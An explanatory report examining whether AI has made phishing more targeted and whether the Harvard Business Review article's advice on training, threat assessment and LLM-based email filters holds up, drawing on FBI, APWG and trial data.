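Phishing complaints fell by 36% in two years while losses grew more than elevenfold, so the average loss per complaint rose from $63 to about $1,127. Better phishing could explain this, but so could a few very large thefts or a change in which cases people file under phishing, and the FBI's totals don't show which. Losses from business email compromise, which is closer to spear phishing, rose by only 3%, less than inflation. Complaints are also a poor measure of volume, because most people who ignore a phishing email never report it to the FBI.

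The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, counts phishing websites instead. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives a total of 1,069,681, up 10% from the previous quarter. The total was 5% lower than a year earlier, when it was 1,130,393 according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2025*. Both totals are lower than the one for the second quarter of 2023, a year before the Harvard Business Review article.

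Other counts for 2026 differ on whether phishing rose or fell. According to *Phishing Activity*, the Cybercrime Information Center collected 43% more phishing reports in May to July than in February to April. Microsoft detected about 7.6 billion phishing emails in the second quarter, with the monthly total falling from 2.7 billion in April to 2.4 billion in June, according to KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026* (2026). Yet June was APWG's busiest month in more than three years. The records show a lot of phishing and large swings from quarter to quarter, but no drastic rise.

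They are also badly suited to detecting the change the article predicted. APWG counts a website once, even if ten thousand identical emails or ten thousand tailored ones can lead to it. Its count of distinct subject lines should be more sensitive, because tailored emails ought to vary more. That count more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, to 83,951, but this only returned it to about its level in the third quarter of 2025. APWG warns that email systems sometimes stop people from forwarding phishing to it, which distorts the number.

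### How much of it involves AI?

Some of the sharpest increases have a known cause that need not involve an LLM. Fraudulent requests for wire transfers rose 88% in one quarter of 2026, and APWG attributes much of the increase to one gang, Scripted Sparrow. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes a payment fraud campaign that reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. Microsoft calls the campaign automated, but software could send bulk email long before LLMs existed.

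In 2025, the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million. The bureau had not tracked this category before, as PPC Land noted in *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, so there is no trend to measure. The security company SOCRadar notes that $632 million of the losses came from investment fraud. Victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI, so the count is probably too low.

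Analysing the emails themselves avoids that problem. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, working with the security company Barracuda, estimated that LLMs wrote 51% of the spam that Barracuda detected in April 2025, but only 14% of the business email compromise attacks. Many criminals had evidently adopted LLMs by then, but mainly for bulk email, which doesn't require research on individual recipients. Using an LLM in place of a human writer also doesn't by itself increase the number of emails. The estimate therefore supports the claim that criminals would use LLMs, but doesn't show that they had moved from generic phishing to spear phishing.

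One widely repeated figure from Microsoft almost certainly comes from a research trial rather than from real attacks. In its Digital Defense Report for 2025, Microsoft wrote that AI-automated phishing emails get a 54% click-through rate, against 12% for standard ones, and that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. All three numbers match those that Heiding and colleagues published from their 101-person trial.

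### Why haven't criminals switched?

If three cents of computing brings in 15 cents, we would expect criminals to tailor every phishing email. The researchers who ran the 101-person study replied that this was "just a matter of time", and there is some support for their view. Czybik and colleagues think their own tool would be straightforward to build from free software, and criminals already use LLMs for the easier task of writing spam. But the prediction has no date, so a lack of change can never count as evidence against it.

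Another possible explanation comes from the profit model. Sending one more generic email costs about a cent and, at a click rate of 3.9%, brings in about 13 cents. Tailoring an existing email brings in 15 cents but costs three times as much. An attacker with plenty of new addresses therefore earns more for each cent spent by sending generic emails to more people. Tailoring becomes the better investment when new addresses run short or when the attacker is targeting the staff of one organisation.

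Scammers may be limited more by their ability to cash out. Tailoring a million emails would add about 45,000 clicks and, at the middle conversion rate, more than 1,000 victims. The gang Scripted Sparrow sends up to 6 million emails a month, which APWG calls "highly targeted". They use fake invoices for executive coaching and a forged exchange with a company executive. The gang also controls a large network of mule accounts for moving stolen money, most of them at US banks. Because its story suits almost any company, it can reach millions of people without researching each one, but more clicks would be of little use to it without more mule accounts.

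Neither explanation rules out a later switch, and one could already be under way without appearing in the totals. Francia and colleagues observe in *Engineered Persuasion* that industry reports measure phishing too differently for anyone to say reliably whether it is becoming more targeted. To find out, someone would have to sample real malicious emails each year and count how many contain facts the sender must have looked up about the recipient.

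## Does the article's advice to companies hold up?

Heiding and colleagues ended the Harvard Business Review article by recommending that managers understand why AI helps phishing attackers more than defenders, work out how serious the threat is to their company or division, and check their current awareness routines. They supplied a four-level scale for the last step.

| Level | Training | Employee satisfaction with it | Person in charge | Reporting and response |
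|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | n/a | Nobody | No reporting routine or incident response plan |
| Basic awareness | Some, for example for new staff | No target | Somebody who handles questions | Basic reporting procedures and a simple plan |
| Intermediate engagement | Quarterly | Above 75% | A manager | Encouragement to report and a thorough plan |
| Advanced preparedness | Monthly | Above 85% | A manager with at least five years' experience | A simple reporting system and a plan that staff often rehearse |

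A company moves up this scale mainly by training more often, raising employee satisfaction and appointing a more experienced manager. No level depends on how many attacks succeed, so a company could reach the top while its staff clicked on phishing links as often as before. The scale also fits poorly with the first recommendation, because the article had just argued that people are harder to patch than software, and the scale grades companies largely on how often they train people.

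The second recommendation is sensible but lacks detail. The article advises managers to weigh the costs and benefits of protection, with an internal team or consultants, but it gives them no way to rate the threat, because its four levels rate protection. Some evidence supports looking at divisions separately. *The Phishing Behaviour Report 2026* (2026), from Pistachio, a company that sells phishing training, compared 18 types of department that had received similarly difficult simulated attacks. The share of people who clicked at least once in a year ranged from 26% in design to 41% in construction, with IT at 29%. But an IT administrator's account can usually open far more of a company's systems than a site manager's, so click rates alone would rank the departments' risk incorrectly.

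### Does training reduce clicks?

The best evidence comes from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), which analysed eight months of simulated phishing sent to more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health. Each employee received one of ten emails about once a month. Anyone who clicked saw a training page, except members of a randomly chosen control group, who saw only an error message. The other four groups got either written advice or an interactive exercise, which was either generic or adapted to the email they had just fallen for.

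Averaged over the ten emails, 13.8% of the control group clicked, against 12.0% of the trained groups (a gap of 1.7 points before rounding). The difference is statistically significant, but in a company of 500 it would mean about 60 clicks per email instead of 69. The choice of email mattered much more. In the control group, 1.6% clicked on a fake Outlook password notice and 31% on a message about vacation policy. The mandatory annual security course made no detectable difference. People who had just finished it clicked about as often as people who had taken it a year earlier.

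One reason is that few people paid attention. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who did not, but careful people may be both more likely to finish an exercise and less likely to click. With written advice, by contrast, each additional page completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. The programme ran roughly monthly, a pace found only at the top level of the article's scale, although in any month only those who clicked received training.

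*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) found no overall benefit from training. The trial covered 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. About half watched video lectures and took a quiz, about half also did interactive exercises, and a control group of 462 was not trained until the study ended. Each person then received one simulated phishing email. Of the trained employees, 10.5% clicked and 9.7% reported the email, compared with 9.8% and 8.9% of the control group. Neither difference was statistically significant.

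The paper's title overstates what its data show. The control group was so small that the 95% confidence interval for the difference in click rates runs from about 2 percentage points lower among trained staff to 3.5 points higher. That range includes a benefit as large as the one found in San Diego, so the two trials do not conflict.

Rozema and Davis also found tentative evidence that training helps against harder emails. They rated each email's difficulty on a scale from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and click rates rose from 7% for easy emails to 15% for hard ones. Training seemed to increase clicks on easy emails and reduce them on hard ones, and the two effects differed by 9 to 10 points. This would matter for AI-written phishing, which should count as hard. But the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because only about 170 untrained people received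 a hard email, assuming the emails were spread evenly.

Companies that sell training report far larger gains. KnowBe4, which supplied San Diego's annual course, says the share of employees likely to fall for phishing drops from about a third to 4.8% after a year of training, according to ITPro's *Employee phishing training is working*. *Security awareness training can curb phishing* (Davison, 2026) reports the company's 2026 figure for Africa, a 79% reduction. These before-and-after figures don't show how much of the drop came from training and how much from a change in the emails. At San Diego, switching from the vacation email to the Outlook one would have cut clicks by 95% without any training.

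Pistachio's 2026 analysis takes more account of difficulty. The company sent 2.47 million simulated attacks to staff at 1,288 organisations and drew its findings from the 648 with a full year of records, according to *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations*. Pogorelec (2026) explained in *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* that the trends over time are based on only 354,962 simulations and compare overlapping but different groups of people at three, six, nine and twelve months.

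Click rates in that analysis rose for six months, while the tests became harder and more frequent. By month twelve click rates had fallen 27% from this peak, the rate at which people gave up their credentials had fallen 41%, and reports had fallen 19%. By the end people reported simulated attacks nearly twice as often as they clicked on them, which Pistachio emphasises, but after month six this ratio improved only because clicks fell faster than reports. The analysis compares stages of a programme rather than trained and untrained people, so it cannot show how much of the decline came from training.

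The fall in lost credentials is still the most interesting figure, because neither of the two trials measured it. Many people who click on a phishing link don't go on to submit a password. Across 14 million recipients of simulated phishing from the security company Fortra, 5.42% clicked and 1.99% submitted a password, according to Campus Technology's *Phishing Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026). Training could in principle stop people from submitting passwords without reducing clicks, and a trial that counts only clicks would miss that effect.

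### The case for reporting

Although an attacker needs only one person to click, a single report may be enough for a company, because its security team can then remove the same message from every other inbox. *Phishing your staff*, from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, defends simulations partly on the ground that they show a company whether people report threats and give it a chance to thank those who do.

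At the financial technology firm, the median report arrived 21 minutes after the email went out. Of the 17 emails that were both reported and clicked, 9 were reported first. Training did not clearly make this more likely. Reports came first for 67% of these emails in the control group, 75% after lectures and 29% after lectures with exercises, but with so few emails, the differences could be due to chance. The trial therefore supports an easy way to report and a team that acts within minutes more than it supports additional lessons. The article's scale does include such reporting and response.

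Tailored phishing weakens this defence somewhat, because there is no identical message to remove. The defence can still work because attackers reuse other features. Czybik and colleagues noted that the sender names in their campaign would have been a reliable sign of phishing once defenders had spotted the pattern.

By 2026 Heiding and colleagues expected less of training than they had in the article. In their journal paper, they cited both trials and called such training "unlikely to offer sufficient protection", especially against AI-enhanced attacks. They now suggest personalising it with an AI tool that would profile each employee, much as their phishing tool did, and teach that person about the attacks most likely to fool them. The tool would also point out public information that helps attackers without benefiting the employee.

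Nobody on the team has tested whether training tailored to each employee works. In the San Diego study, training adapted to the email did no better than generic training, although adapting it to the person might. Someone who closes a generic page within ten seconds may well close a personal one too. The company would also be keeping a file on each employee's weaknesses, which would be valuable to thieves. Many companies cannot simply drop their existing training, because insurers or regulators often require it, according to the University of Chicago's *New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training*.

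### Does AI favour the attacker?

The first recommendation depends on the claim that AI favors attackers in phishing. The article argued that LLMs make it easy to deceive people while people remain hard to train, whereas in areas such as spotting malicious network traffic, AI helps both sides. The training trials support the claim that people are hard to train. But a company can also have software examine an email before any employee sees it, and that software can improve as quickly as the attacker's. Whether attackers keep an advantage therefore depends on how well AI detects phishing.

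The article describes a test in which researchers gave 20 phishing emails and four legitimate ones to GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM and LLaMA. Claude recognised some phishing that was not obvious, while other models missed obvious cases. When the researchers repeated a question about the same email, the estimated chance of malicious intent could vary between 40% and 80%, and asking a model whether it was certain often changed the result.

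When the team asked the models whether an email was suspicious instead of what its intention was, the chance of a correct detection more than doubled. The team reported no significant increase in false alarms, but it tested only four legitimate emails, which is far too few to tell. In a later test of five models, the same change of question led Mistral's model to raise many false alarms.

The team then ran a larger test with the two most promising models. An email counted as flagged if the model gave it a more than 50% chance of being suspicious.

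| Emails | Number | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 18 | 11% | 0% |
| AI-written, for participants in the 101-person trial | 51 | 15% | 100% |
| AI-written, for invented people | 250 | 18% | 100% |
| Everyday phishing from online databases | 53 | 69% | 81% |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 55% | 100% |

Claude caught 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. GPT-4o caught only about a quarter, so Claude's result doesn't show that LLMs in general detect phishing well. Both models are now old, and current ones may do better.

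The 97.25% detection rate also reflects the mix of emails. Of the 363 emails, 301 were AI-written, all produced by the team's tool from the same template of instructions. If they share a giveaway, a model that can detect it will catch them all. Claude often gave the sender's address as a reason for suspicion. All ten of its misses were everyday phishing emails, so a company that mostly receives that kind should expect a detection rate nearer 81%.

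False alarms are the larger uncertainty. There were none in 18 legitimate emails, but the true rate could still be as high as about 15%, and even 1% would cause trouble. If an office receives 10,000 emails, ten of them phishing, a filter that catches 97% of phishing and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would raise about 110 alarms, 100 of them false. A test would need roughly 3,000 legitimate emails with no false alarms to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. Heiding and colleagues acknowledged that their unbalanced sample limits what they can say about ordinary email, yet they concluded that the technology is "ready and effective".

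Other researchers are more cautious. According to *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026), LLMs that judge emails on their own often flag too many legitimate ones. The paper describes a filter that also gives the model some of the recipient's past legitimate emails and the reputation of any links. This is close to the filter the Harvard Business Review article imagined, which would learn each user's routines. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3. They found that LLMs can detect phishing with over 90% accuracy but that attackers could manipulate them, and concluded that such systems need substantial hardening before companies use them.

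Heiding and colleagues put the cost of screening at $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails and estimated that most LLMs would already save a company more than they cost. The savings depend on how much of the company's mail is phishing, because the company also pays to screen legitimate emails. If one email in 100 is phishing, screening costs 30 to 90 cents per phishing email, while the attacker in their profit model spends about five cents, plus any time, to produce it.

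Existing filters can do very badly. The university's commercial spam filter and threat management system flagged only 1 of the 3,949 emails that Czybik and colleagues tested on it. Nobody has tested Claude on those emails or the university's system on Heiding's emails, so we can't tell from the two results how much an LLM would add.

Attackers do seem to have the advantage over trained employees and at least one commercial filter. It is unclear whether they also have it over a filter built on a good LLM. In the 2026 paper, Heiding and colleagues gave a better reason to expect attackers to stay ahead for a while. Attackers can adopt AI immediately, whereas a company has to change its systems and policies and win its users' trust.

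### What the article leaves out

The only measure on the article's scale that limits the harm after somebody clicks is an incident response plan. Czybik and colleagues put such measures first, arguing that some people will always click. They recommend giving each account only the access its owner needs, dividing the network so that an intruder cannot move freely through it, and opening risky files in isolation. They would also require multi-factor authentication for every critical service, so that a password alone is not enough to log in. Their experiment did not test any of these defences, but the reasoning is strong, because each of San Diego's 60 clicks in a company of 500 still gives an attacker a chance.

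Some kinds of multi-factor login protect against phishing better than others. A person who types a password into a fake page may also type in a one-time code. Passkeys and hardware security keys prevent this because they work only with the website where their owner registered them, so a look-alike site receives nothing it can reuse. This phishing-resistant login does not depend on the employee's judgement, so a more persuasive email does not weaken it.

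No login measure stops an employee from paying a fake invoice. In the FBI's figures for 2025, losses from business email compromise were about 14 times those from phishing and spoofing. The obvious safeguard is a payment rule that requires staff to confirm any new bank details by calling a number they already have, and a second person to approve large transfers. Neither the Harvard Business Review article nor Czybik and colleagues recommend such a rule. The LLM output in the article's own detection test came closer, with advice to verify a tempting offer on the company's official website.

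Czybik and colleagues also recommend teaching staff about personalised phishing, though they acknowledge that the evidence on training is mixed. If this teaching cut clicks by about an eighth, as training did at San Diego, the click rate for their tool's tailored emails would fall from 10.4% to about 9.1%, still well above the 5.9% for generic phishing among comparable staff.

Their remaining recommendation is to publish less information that anyone can link to an email address. Universities and public bodies cannot hide who works for them, so the team suggests removing only unnecessary details. The team's own results give some reason to doubt this advice, because the people with the longest profiles were the least likely to click on a tailored email. Shortening a long profile might even have made the small models' emails in that experiment more effective, though a stronger model could probably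 make better use of the extra material. Which details a company removes may matter more than how many. Emails that named a coworker and a shared project stood out in the survey of US workers, so companies could start with public pages that list everyone on a project.
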